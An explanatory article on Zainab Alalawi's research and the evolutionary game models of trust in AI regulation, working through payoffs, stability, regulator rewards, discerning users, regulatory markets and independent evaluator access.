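# Zainab Alalawi and the evolutionary game models of trust in AI regulation

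## Alalawi's work and the game theory behind it

Zainab Alalawi researches evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population when individuals copy those who earn more. Alalawi received a doctorate from Teesside University in Middlesbrough, England, in 2024. Most of Alalawi's papers apply the theory to healthcare. The exception, *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), models AI users, developers and regulators as three populations to determine when developers will build safe systems, regulators will enforce the rules and users will trust the result.

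In the basic version of their model, regulators never gain by enforcing the rules, so enforcement dies out and developers ignore them. It helps if governments reward regulators who catch unsafe developers, which leads to some safe development as long as the AI is not too risky for users. It also helps if users adopt AI only when they know that the regulator enforces the rules. This leads to enforcement, safe AI and trust together, provided that enforcement is cheap enough.

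The paper lists its eleven authors alphabetically, so Alalawi's name coming first doesn't indicate who led the work. The corresponding author is the computer scientist The Anh Han, one of Alalawi's two doctoral supervisors. The group wrote the paper at a workshop on modelling AI governance, which Han organised at Teesside University on 12–14 March 2024 with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The university's workshop page lists the same eleven people as participants and the paper as the outcome. A preprint came out that month. The peer-reviewed version, *Trust AI regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2025), went online in the journal *Applied Mathematics and Computation* on 15 July 2025, in an issue dated 1 January 2026. Its abstract makes the same claims as the preprint's in slightly different words, with "safe"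 replacing "trustworthy" in two places.

Teesside University does not list Alalawi among the participants in a second workshop in March 2025, and she is not a listed author of the resulting papers on news media and language-model agents. She also does not seem to have discussed AI policy in interviews or opinion pieces, so her personal views cannot be inferred from the joint paper.

### The healthcare models

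The author-index entry for Zainab Alalawi (ORCID 0000-0003-2952-6076) lists four papers from 2019 to 2026. Three are about Britain's National Health Service and its dealings with private providers.

*Pathways to Good Healthcare Services and Patient Satisfaction* (2019), by Alalawi, Han, Yifeng Zeng (Alalawi's second supervisor) and Aiman Elragig, describes a game between public providers, private providers and patients. In each round, one member of each population plays, and each player either cooperates or defects. Providers cooperate by offering or paying for treatment, and patients by accepting it. A cooperating provider always pays for investment. If the patient accepts, the provider also pays for treatment or management and gains a better reputation. The patient gains in health, with a 20% bonus when both providers cooperate.

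Each cost in the model is set to 1. With a reputation benefit of 2, a provider that treats a willing patient breaks even (2 − 1 − 1 = 0), and one whose patient declines treatment loses its investment. A provider that defects incurs no cost. With these payoffs, the three populations spent 99% of their time in the state where everybody defects.

Alalawi and colleagues then let patients punish defecting providers. A patient could pay 0.5, representing the legal fees of a negligence complaint, to make the provider lose 1.5. When the patient's health benefit was above 1, full cooperation occurred at least 79.6% of the time. But punishment added only about 1% when the reputation benefit was higher, and average cooperation was nearly the same with and without punishment across 10,000 random combinations of parameters. They judged punishment too costly for what it achieved, and they had not yet checked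 the model against real healthcare data. *Modelling Cooperation in a Dynamic Healthcare System*, a short companion piece by Alalawi, Han and colleagues (2019), reports the same results. Both papers propose studying punishment by an institution next.

A year later, Alalawi, Zeng and Han (2020), in *Toward Understanding the Interplay between Public and Private Healthcare Providers and Patients*, simulated the agents one by one. This let them drop the earlier model's assumptions that agents hardly ever try a new strategy at random and that the three populations are the same size. As agents tried random strategies more often, cooperation fell where it had been common and rose where it had been rare, until half of each population cooperated. When there were only ten or five providers of each kind for a hundred patients, patients cooperated less.

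Alalawi's doctoral thesis, *A Pathway to Better Cooperation in the Healthcare Business Model* (June 2024), brought this work together. According to its abstract, patients are hard to win over when providers lack capacity, but also lose interest when providers meet demand well. These findings are hard to reconcile without the details of each setting.

The AI paper has much the same structure, with three populations of a hundred and two strategies in each, giving eight possible combinations. It cites *Pathways* and one other work for its method of handling three populations at once. Punishment now comes from an institution, the regulator, which has to find it worthwhile.

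### Payoffs, copying and the long run

*Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) traces the field to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed contests between animals as games. A payoff is what a player gets from an encounter. In biology a higher payoff means more offspring, and in models of society it means more imitators. A strategy's payoff depends on what the other players do, so its success can change as it spreads.

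Both the healthcare and the AI models use a copying rule called the Fermi rule, after a formula of the same shape in physics. An individual A looks at a randomly chosen individual B from the same population and adopts B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where f_A and f_B are the two payoffs and β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss. At very large β, A nearly always copies a better-paid B and almost never a worse-paid one.

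In the AI paper's model, a sale is worth 4 to a developer and following the safety rules costs 0.5. When users buy and nobody enforces the rules, a compliant developer therefore earns 3.5, while a rival who breaks them earns 4. With the paper's β of 0.1, the chance that the compliant developer copies the rival is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05)), or about 51%, and the chance that the rival copies the compliant developer is about 49%.

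That pull is very weak, but it accumulates. If individuals only copied each other, every population would eventually become uniform and stay that way, because nobody different would be left to copy. Modellers therefore add mutation, in which someone occasionally tries a strategy at random. They often assume that mutation is so rare that each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one appears. The chance that it takes over is called its fixation probability. In a population of 100 developers with the payoffs above, a lone rule-breaker takes over a compliant population about 4.9% of the time, while a lone complier takes over a population of rule-breakers about 0.035% of the time. If the two strategies had equal payoffs, either newcomer would have a 1% chance.

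Rare mutation also simplifies the calculation, because each population is nearly always uniform and the whole system is therefore nearly always in one of eight states. Alalawi and colleagues label each state with three letters. The first shows whether users trust (T) or not (N), the second whether developers comply (C) or defect (D), and the third whether regulators enforce (C) or defect (D). In TCD, for example, users trust and developers comply, but regulators do not enforce. The fixation probabilities determine how often the system moves from one state to another, which in turn determines the stationary distribution, the share of time that the system spends in each state over the long run. If users always trusted and regulators never enforced, so that only developers could change, the fixation probabilities above would have developers defect 99.3% of the time, even though the payoff gap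 is only one eighth and the odds of copying are nearly even.

The other main tool, replicator dynamics, leaves chance out. It treats each population as infinitely large and follows the share x of a strategy with the equation

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_1 − f_2)

where f_1 is the average payoff of that strategy and f_2 that of the alternative. The share grows when the strategy pays better than its alternative. For a given payoff gap it grows fastest when the population is evenly split, and it stands still when everybody or nobody uses the strategy. The AI model needs three such equations, one for each population, and they depend on each other because a developer's payoff depends on what users and regulators do. Modellers look for the points where all three shares stand still, and test whether the system returns to them after a small push. The equations can also reveal that the outcome depends on where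 the populations start, or that they go round in a cycle without ever settling. A stationary distribution averages over such cycles.

Classical game theory usually assumes that players know the whole game and work out their best reply. Alalawi and colleagues chose to model imitation instead because it doesn't require full rationality or complete information. This is sensible for AI regulation, since firms and public bodies have little data on how safety precautions or enforcement will affect them. But the models still make the nontrivial assumptions that regulators can see how well other regulators are doing and are inclined to imitate those doing better.

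### The race between developers

Han's earlier models of the AI race included competing developers but not users. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; published in a journal in 2020) models teams competing for supremacy in some area of AI, which takes a certain number of rounds to reach. A safe team pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips the cost and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p_r it suffers a disaster and loses all it has earned. Every round brings a small benefit, and the first team to finish wins a large prize, which is shared if teams finish together. Adding teams that start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move made little difference in short races.

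In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe teams share it. Two unsafe teams also share it, s times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p_r. Safety is therefore better for the teams as a group when (1 − p_r)s < 1, or p_r > 1 − 1/s. Whether teams copy safe or unsafe behaviour depends on a different threshold, because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind of opponent, safety earns more only when p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

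Between the two thresholds lies the trouble. For unsafe teams that are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, Han and colleagues get these zones:

| Zone | Risk of disaster | Better for the teams as a group | What copying leads to | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | below 0.33 | unsafe | unsafe | lowers welfare |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | safe | unsafe | raises welfare |
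| Compliance | above 0.78 | safe | safe | none |

In a short race with more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because a larger field is more likely to include a team that cuts corners and wins. In a long race, where the benefits of each round matter more than the prize at the end, the dilemma reverses. Teams play safe in some low-risk conditions where they would earn more by taking risks, and the authors conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking.

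That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as welfare. In the race model, it is the average payoff of the racing teams. The thresholds for short races held up even when disasters harmed several racers, but the people who would use the product are not players. Regulation is a fixed probability that unsafe work is discovered and earns nothing that round. Nobody in the model pays for the monitoring or decides whether to do it.

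*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) later examined how the race changes when some competitors have more connections than others. In the original model, any team can meet any other. Placing the teams on a regular grid, where each has the same number of neighbours, changed almost nothing. On scale-free networks, where a few teams have very many connections and most have few, unsafe development became much less common in nearly all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that real inequality among firms may reduce the need for regulation, and that a regulator could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected participants.

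The other paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), dealt with a practical weakness in the zones. A regulator has to know the speed and the risk to tell which zone it is in, and early in a technology's life it usually knows neither. Punishing all unsafe work would help in the dilemma zone but do harm in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues instead let two teams agree before the race to work safely, and penalized only a team that signed and then broke its word. A team that declined to sign could take risks without punishment. Either the betrayed partner or an outside institution could impose the penalty, which slowed the offender down. In the simulations, voluntary commitments left useful risk-taking alone and produced more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment without commitments did. Han and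 colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations as the outside institution, but in their model it always does its job and has no payoff of its own.

### Regulators with interests of their own

Simon Powers, Linnyk and ten colleagues criticised that picture, which they called the triangle model of AI governance, in their 2023 article *The stuff we swim in*. Two of the twelve, Powers and Han, also worked on the AI regulation paper. In the triangle model, a regulator certifies an AI system and makes rules for the company that creates it, and the public trusts the system because it trusts the company and the regulator. According to Powers and colleagues, this ignores that companies and regulators "can have objectives of their own", which need not benefit the person who relies on them.

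They accept that regulation works where conditions change slowly, and cite the link in many countries between compulsory vehicle inspections and road accidents. As a counterexample they give the CumEx tax scandal, in which the authorities found loopholes only when people were already exploiting them. They expect AI to resemble the second case, because the technology moves faster than the rules. They think that whether trust is justified also depends on culture, knowledge, nature, structural power and the state of technology, and that academics and the media should judge AI independently. The examples illustrate the argument more than they prove it. The article also proposes describing all this with equations from many-body physics, but the proposal is only a sketch, and the point about regulators' motives does not depend on it.

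Alalawi and colleagues built that point into their model's payoffs. Their regulators can be public bodies or private auditors, and a government that delegates enforcement to an audit firm faces a principal–agent problem because the firm has its own profits to look after. Regulators in the model therefore bear the cost of enforcement and, like developers, copy peers who earn more. Users also decide whether to adopt the AI, and regulators receive funding only if they do.

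The new model largely leaves out the race between developers, because a developer's payoff now depends on users and regulators and no longer on how fast other developers move. The authors list competition between AI companies among the things their model does not fully capture.

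## Why regulators in the model stop enforcing, and what rewards change

Each encounter in the model of Alalawi and colleagues involves one random user, one random developer and one random regulator. The user either trusts the AI system and adopts it, or does not use it. When a user adopts a safe system, each party gains 4, because the user benefits from the system, the developer makes a sale and the regulator receives its funding. Following the safety rules costs a developer 0.5 (c_P), whether or not anyone buys the product. Enforcing them costs a regulator c_R, which is 0.5 when enforcement is cheap and 5 when it is expensive.

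An enforcing regulator always catches an unsafe developer whose system the user has adopted. The developer then loses 1.5 (the fine, u), which nobody in the model receives, and the regulator loses another 0.5 (v) by carrying out the punishment.

A user who adopts an unsafe system gets a payoff of 4ε, instead of the 4 a safe system gives. ε is called the risk factor, although a higher value means less risk. At ε = 0.5, unsafe AI is worth half as much to the user as safe AI. At ε = 0, unsafe AI is worthless to the user, and below zero it does net harm.

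With cheap enforcement, the payoffs are:

| State | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCC | 4 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| TCD | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| TDC | 4ε | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3 |
| TDD | 4ε | 4 | 4 |
| NCC | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| NCD | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| NDC | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| NDD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Without a reward, enforcement dies out

The regulator's column already contains the main result. Whatever users and developers do, a regulator that enforces earns less than one that does not. If x is the share of users who trust and y the share of developers who comply, the average shortfall is

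c_R + x(1 − y)v

The first term is the cost of enforcing at all. The second is the cost of punishing, which arises only when an unsafe developer has found a buyer. Because both are costs, the shortfall can never become a gain.

The regulator's funding does not appear in this expression because a regulator receives it whenever the user adopts, whether or not it enforces. The fine does not appear either, because only the developer pays it. Raising the fine from 1.5 to 1,500 would therefore not keep regulators enforcing. It would make developers more careful while some regulators still enforced, but regulators would go on copying those who earned more by not enforcing.

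As regulators stop enforcing, developers stop complying. A developer's payoff from complying exceeds its payoff from defecting by uxz − c_P, where z is the share of regulators that enforce. With the values above, complying is the better choice only while xz is greater than 1/3, which no longer holds as z shrinks towards zero.

Whether users then adopt AI depends only on ε. A user who trusts gets 4(y + ε(1 − y)) more than one who stays away, or 4ε once every developer is unsafe. If ε is above zero, all users end up adopting unsafe AI (TDD). At ε = 0.1, each gets 0.4, a tenth of what safe AI would give them. If ε is below zero, no users adopt AI (NDD).

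The second outcome, NDD, is also bad for regulators, who earn nothing, whereas each would earn 3.5 in TCC. But a single regulator that starts enforcing bears the whole cost and wins back no users, because users in this version cannot tell it from the others. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that safe AI and full trust cannot be achieved under these conditions, however severely developers are punished.

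### A reward for catching unsafe developers

The first remedy is for governments to pay a regulator b_fo each time it catches an unsafe developer whose system a user has adopted. (The other, letting users base their trust on the regulator's record, changes the users' payoffs as well.) Enforcing now earns a regulator

x(1 − y)(b_fo − v) − c_R

more than not enforcing. This can be positive, but only if b_fo is greater than v + c_R, which is 1 when enforcement is cheap and 5.5 when it is expensive.

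Suppose that enforcement has a low cost, the reward is 2 and all users trust. The reward minus the cost of punishing is then 1.5. Enforcing earns a regulator 1 more than not enforcing when every developer is unsafe, the same when a third are, and 0.5 less when none are, because there is nobody to catch. So TCC, the state that the reward is meant to bring about, cannot last.

The result is a cycle:

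1. More than a third of developers are unsafe. Regulators that enforce earn more, and others copy them.
2. Once more than a third of regulators enforce, the risk of a fine outweighs the cost of safety, and developers begin to comply.
3. Once more than two thirds of developers comply, there are too few left to catch. Regulators stop enforcing.
4. Once fewer than a third of regulators enforce, cutting corners pays again. Unsafe developers spread until they make up more than a third, and the cycle restarts.

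The logarithm of the odds of compliance, ln(y/(1 − y)), changes at the rate 1.5z − 0.5. Over a full cycle, it returns to its starting value, so 1.5z − 0.5 averages zero and enforcement averages 1/3. The same argument for regulators gives an average compliance of 2/3.

A user who always trusts therefore earns 4(2/3 + ε/3) on average, which is positive when ε is above −2. This threshold is calculated from the paper's equations and does not appear in the paper. So users could gain overall even when an unsafe system does them up to twice as much harm as a safe one does good.

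In general, average compliance is 1 − c_R/(b_fo − v) and average enforcement is c_P/u. A larger fine does not make developers safer on average, because regulators respond by enforcing less. Doubling the fine to 3 would halve average enforcement to 1/6 and leave compliance at 2/3. A larger reward for regulators does make developers safer. Doubling b_fo − v to 3 would raise compliance to 5/6. Halving the cost of enforcement would do the same, which supports the paper's proposal to subsidise organisations that make AI regulation more effective.

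But trust has to be established first. Alalawi and colleagues solved the equations numerically with all three shares starting at either one tenth or one half. Users came to trust from both starting points at ε = 0.01, only from one half at ε = −0.5, and from neither at ε = −1.

In the last case, every share starts at one half and ε is −1, so users exactly break even. But xz is only 1/4, less than the 1/3 that makes compliance worthwhile, so developers start to cut corners. Users then lose by trusting and stop, which leaves fewer catches to reward. The system ends in NDD, although users would have gained on average if they had all trusted from the start.

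### Errors in the preprint's analysis

The March 2024 preprint contains a few mathematical slips. The most misleading is its claim that TCD is stable when ε is negative and the fine exceeds the cost of safety, which would mean that developers stay safe with nobody enforcing. An equilibrium is stable only if all its eigenvalues, the rates at which small disturbances grow, are negative. The preprint's own formula gives developers' eigenvalue at TCD as c_P, which is positive. This matches the payoff table, where developers do better by defecting when nobody enforces. The preprint correctly calls TCD unstable when ε is positive, and the same is true when ε is negative because this eigenvalue doesn't depend on the sign of ε.

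Another slip concerns a point at which all three populations are mixed and stand still. The share of enforcing regulators there should be

z* = c_P(b_fo − v) / (u c_R(1 − ε))

but the preprint leaves out c_R. At ε = −0.5, with the values used above, this gives 1/3 instead of 2/3. The preprint also says that the point requires b_fo to be less than v, when it has to be greater, or the share of trusting users would be negative. Neither mistake affects the main conclusions, because the point is unstable and the populations don't settle there.

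With all users trusting, these equations produce a family of closed loops, one inside another, rather than the "stable limit cycle" that Alalawi and colleagues describe. A stable limit cycle draws in nearby paths, so a system knocked off course returns to it. In the worked example, the equations keep the quantity y²(1 − y)z(1 − z)² constant, so the system stays on the loop where it starts unless a shock moves it to another. Nothing then brings it back. The averages of 2/3 and 1/3 are the same on every loop, but the size of the swings depends on where the system started and what shocks it has had since.

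### Why small populations lose trust more easily

Alalawi and colleagues also ran the model with 100 individuals in each population and rare mutation. When enforcement was only a small burden on regulators and ε was above zero, users trusted the AI regardless of what regulators did. Small rewards left the system in TDD, and larger ones produced a mixture of TCC, TCD and TDC. When ε was below zero, trust did not evolve at any level of reward, even though the equations for infinite populations allow it at ε = −0.5.

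The difference comes from how far the cycle swings. With rare mutation, the populations change one at a time, so the cycle runs all the way to TDD. At ε = −0.5 and a reward of 2, a user in TDD gains 2 by leaving, while a regulator gains 1 by enforcing. A lone user who leaves has an 18% chance of being copied by the whole population, compared with 9.5% for a lone regulator who enforces. In about two cases out of three, users therefore abandon the technology before regulators start enforcing.

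Once the system is in NDD, nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In the stationary distribution calculated from the paper's payoffs for this case, the system is in NDD about 98% of the time, and users trust about 1% of the time.

Alalawi and colleagues expect rewards to help only if the technology is "not too risky". That limit lies at ε = 0 in the finite-population runs, but could be as low as −2 in the infinite-population equations if trust is already widespread. Real AI industries have few firms, so the finite version fits them better. But firms and regulators also try new things much more often than the assumption of rare mutation allows, so neither number should be taken as a real-world estimate.

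### Paying auditors unless they fail

Three of the paper's eleven authors had already studied rewards for regulators and argued against paying them for each violation they catch. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a regulatory market, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. In such a market, governments set safety targets, and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet them.

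The model has 50 regulators and 50 companies. The companies race each other, as in Han's earlier work. A regulator first chooses its quality. A high-quality regulator makes a loss of 1 and detects an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a low-quality one breaks even and detects nothing. Companies see this choice before they act, so a company can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when it faces a high-quality regulator.

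The government cannot observe quality directly, and Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying for it. A "bounty" is a payment for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant incentive" goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
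|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if quality is high | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

At this size the bounty never covers the cost of quality. A bounty above about 1.67 would cover it when companies are always unsafe, but no bounty helps when companies adjust to the regulator, because a good regulator then has no unsafe companies to catch. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), renames bounties "adversarial incentives" and reports that spending more on them would not reduce risk. Adding them to vigilant incentives only weakened the vigilant incentives.

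Vigilant incentives make high-quality regulation worthwhile when companies adjust, as long as the payment exceeds the loss of 1. But if companies are always safe, a regulator saves 1 by becoming lax, and unsafe behaviour can return. If companies are always unsafe, a payment of 1.2 is too small to make regulators improve. High-quality regulation became common but not universal in the simulations.

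Adopting vigilant incentives would not stop the cycle in Alalawi and colleagues' model. A regulator that enforces would always keep the payment, and one that does not would lose it only when it met an unsafe developer whose system had been adopted. The difference in what they receive is the payment times x(1 − y), the same as with the reward for catching. Once all developers comply, regulators that do not enforce also keep the payment, and they save the cost of enforcement.

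The advantage of vigilant incentives therefore depends on companies knowing how good their regulator is and responding to it. When they do, companies under a lax regulator soon become unsafe, and the regulator loses its payment. If companies learn about enforcement only slowly, by copying each other, lax regulators can go unpunished for a long time.

Vigilant incentives also work only if the government can find out what its regulators have missed. Bova and colleagues accept that this takes independent monitoring of AI companies, and they list collusion and regulatory capture as further obstacles. They argue that bounties have practical problems too, since regulators could invent or exaggerate violations to get paid.

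They still prefer the market to direct government regulation. In their model, a government regulator with the same detection rate deters all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone of Han's race model, where copying leads to too little safety. But it also slows companies down where risk-taking would be better for the group. Private regulators do this less because they stop investing in quality when it fails to deter anyone.

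Like the earlier race model, this comparison doesn't count harm to the public when measuring welfare. For large language models, the authors suggest illustrative values of around 50% for disaster risk and a fourfold speed advantage from skipping safety. They find that regulation would then mostly be excessive. When they added harms to outsiders equal to 20% of the social benefit of getting AI sooner, regulatory markets did much more good. With large enough harms, over-regulation was no longer an important concern.

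Lawmakers have since taken up the idea. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026 with up to five such verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from liability failed.

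Under these proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Neither model includes that conflict of interest. In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, a strict regulator receives the same funding as a lax one. If developers could take their business elsewhere, a strict regulator would also lose funding, and the reward for catching unsafe developers would have to be larger to compensate. AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that the organisation judging the risk has its own capital at stake. This resembles a vigilant incentive because an insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for it, but only after the harm has led to a claim.

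## Users who trust only when regulators enforce

Alalawi and colleagues' other proposed remedy depends on discerning users, who adopt an AI system only when its regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules. The paper also calls them "critical users" and describes their trust as conditional. Each regulator's reputation is public before an encounter begins, so discerning users don't adopt a system overseen by a lax regulator.

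Users in this version are either discerning or never use AI. With cheap enforcement and no reward for catching unsafe developers, the payoffs when users are discerning are:

| State | User | Developer | Regulator | Regulator if users always trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCC | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| TCD | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| TDC | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| TDD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The T now means only that users are willing to trust a strict regulator. In TCD and TDD, no regulator is strict, so nobody uses AI.

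When users trust only regulators that enforce, a regulator that stops enforcing while developers comply loses 3.5 instead of gaining 0.5. It saves the cost of enforcement but loses its users and the funding (b_R) that comes with them. Conditional trust also solves the problem of the lone strict regulator, because discerning users can tell it from the others.

But they cannot tell safe developers from unsafe ones. If a strict regulator oversees an unsafe developer, a discerning user still adopts the system and gets 4ε, and the regulator fines the developer afterwards. Fines are therefore still needed to make developers comply.

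### When trust, safety and enforcement last together

Let x be the share of users who are discerning, y the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce. The advantage of each strategy over its alternative is then:

- being discerning, for a user: b_U z(y + ε(1 − y)), where b_U is the benefit of safe AI
- complying, for a developer: uxz − c_P
- enforcing, for a regulator: b_R x − c_R + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y)

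The important new term is b_R x, the funding that a regulator earns by enforcing. Alalawi and colleagues leave out the stability analysis because they consider it similar to the one for rewards. The same method, however, gives the opposite result for TCC.

In TCC, all three shares equal 1. The state is stable if anyone who changes strategy alone ends up worse off. A user who gives up AI loses b_U. A developer who cuts corners saves the cost of safety, c_P, but pays the fine, u, so stability requires u > c_P. A regulator that stops enforcing saves the cost of enforcement, c_R, but loses its funding, b_R, so stability also requires b_R > c_R.

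The risk factor ε does not matter here because there are no unsafe systems to adopt, and nor does the reward b_fo, because there is nobody to catch. Once trust, compliance and enforcement are all in place, they can therefore last without any payment from the government, however dangerous unsafe AI would be.

In both of the paper's settings, the fine of 1.5 exceeds the 0.5 cost of safety, and a regulator's funding is 4. TCC is stable when enforcement costs 0.5 but not when it costs 5, because a regulator then gains 1 by becoming lax.

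The simulations with 100 individuals in each population agree with this result. When enforcement was cheap, discerning users led to trust, safe AI and enforcement at every level of reward, whether ε was positive or negative. At ε = −0.5 and with no reward, the paper's payoffs imply that the system spends about 99.9% of its time in TCC. With users who always trust, the system was nearly always in NDD, even with a reward of 2.

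### When enforcement is expensive

Discerning users can make everybody worse off if enforcement costs too much. Suppose enforcement costs 5 and ε is 0.5. If users always trust, the outcome is TDD, where users get 2 and developers and regulators get 4 each. Discerning users don't adopt AI because regulators don't enforce, so all three groups get nothing.

Alalawi and colleagues found this drop in adoption in their simulations and attributed it to regulators restricting access to AI they consider unsafe. But regulators in the payoff table can't block products. Users turn products down because they follow a rule that, without enforcement, ignores how good the product is.

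Rewards help somewhat. When all users are discerning and all developers unsafe, regulators do better by enforcing if the reward b_fo exceeds v + c_R − b_R, which is 1.5. With users who always trust, the reward must exceed 5.5. A reward cannot stabilise TCC, however, because it disappears when developers comply. The simulations instead cycled from TCC to TCD, TDD, TDC and back, but only when ε was positive. When unsafe AI did net harm and the cost of enforcement was high, neither trust nor safety emerged.

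### Why the starting point still matters

Even a stable state may be hard to reach, depending on how common trust, compliance and enforcement are at the start. When all three shares start at one half and ε is −1, discerning users lead to TCC even without a reward, whereas a reward of 2 failed to preserve trust earlier. Enforcing initially earns a regulator 1.375 more than not enforcing, so enforcement spreads fast enough to make compliance worthwhile before many users leave.

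When the three shares start at one tenth instead, with no reward and ε at −0.5, all of them fall. The few discerning users bring an enforcing regulator 0.4 in expected funding, less than the 0.5 that enforcement costs. Developers gain by cutting corners, and adopting AI mostly harms discerning users. Once no regulator enforces, discerning users never adopt AI and earn the same as users who always reject it, so copying can no longer rebuild trust.

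If every developer is unsafe, enforcement pays only when the share of discerning users exceeds

c_R / (b_R + b_fo − v)

When enforcement is cheap, this is one seventh without a reward and one eleventh with a reward of 2. A government could therefore use rewards to start enforcement and withdraw them later.

This problem does not show up in the finite-population simulations. When nobody enforces, the number of discerning users drifts at random until there are eventually enough of them for a strict regulator to succeed. A stationary distribution covers such a long period that the starting point no longer matters, but a real industry may not have that much time.

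### The argument step by step

The case for discerning users runs as follows:

1. Users know whether a regulator enforces, and adopt AI only if it does.
2. A regulator earns its funding only when users adopt, so enforcing pays.
3. Enforcement makes it cheaper for developers to comply than to risk a fine.
4. Compliance makes AI safe, so users gain by adopting it.

Each step holds in the model but relies on simplifications. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that they gave each group only a few strategies. They defend the model as "a tool for thinking through what assumptions policymakers must make" and call for real-world tests of its predictions.

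### Users who trust everyone

The model never lets discerning users compete with users who always trust. If both were available, a user who always trusts would earn

b_U(1 − z)(y + ε(1 − y))

more than a discerning one. This is the value of the AI systems that discerning users turn down because the regulator is lax.

When every regulator enforces, both kinds of user adopt the same safe systems and earn 4, so nothing stops discerning users from gradually disappearing. If a few regulators become lax while most developers still comply, users who always trust earn more than discerning users, because they also benefit from safe products under lax regulators. At ε = −0.5, discerning users do better only when fewer than a third of developers comply, and they never do better if ε is positive.

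Enforcement could survive the loss of many discerning users. When all developers comply, a regulator gains by enforcing as long as the share of discerning users is above c_R/b_R, which is one eighth when the cost of enforcement is low. Below that share, enforcement declines, and then compliance does too. Users then have a reason to become discerning again only if unsafe AI does net harm. If it is still mildly useful, the system can settle in TDD, where users trust, developers don't comply and regulators don't enforce.

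Discerning users therefore benefit everyone else, who can use safe AI without being careful themselves. Checking a regulator's record also takes effort, which later models include.

Survey research gives only indirect evidence on whether people trust AI only when regulators enforce the rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether governments have the power to enforce rules on AI development effectively. But it combined their answers with those to two other questions into a measure of trust in government, and used that measure as a possible explanation for people's views on regulation. It did not test whether enforcement makes people trust AI.

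*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes a 2024 interview study with AI auditors in the United States. According to the study, users' trust in AI can suffer because auditors' methods vary widely and users know much less than auditors do. This suggests that more audits do not necessarily give users a signal they can act on. Researchers could test the effect of enforcement directly by telling some participants that a regulator enforces its rules and others that it does not, then recording who uses the AI.

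### How regulators get their money

Discerning users have power over regulators only because b_R depends on adoption. Suppose that a regulator received b_R whatever users did, like an agency with a fixed budget. The advantage of enforcing would then be

−c_R + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y)

which is the same as in the version with rewards and users who always trust. Full compliance would again leave regulators with a cost and no benefit, and TCC would be unstable.

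Only part of a regulator's funding has to depend on adoption. If that part is a share s, TCC needs s·b_R to exceed c_R, so the share must be more than one eighth when enforcement is cheap (c_R = 0.5). But linking a regulator's income to adoption gives it an interest in the product's success. This is harmless in the model because a regulator can attract users only by really enforcing. If it could look strict without enforcing, and do so for less than 0.5, it would earn more that way.

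### What the public can know about an evaluator

The model assumes that users learn each regulator's record at no cost and without error. The argument would still hold if users made small errors. Suppose users recognise a strict regulator with probability h and mistake a lax one for strict with probability m. In TCC, regulators do better by enforcing if (h − m)b_R > c_R, so with low-cost enforcement h must exceed m by more than one eighth. Developers keep complying if h is above one third. The harder problem is whether outsiders can tell good evaluators from bad ones at all.

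An agreement between the AI developer Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gives an idea of how much the public can see. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all the relevant information because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

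Сизов (2026) quotes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

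On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, which is broader than the categories in the October terms. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

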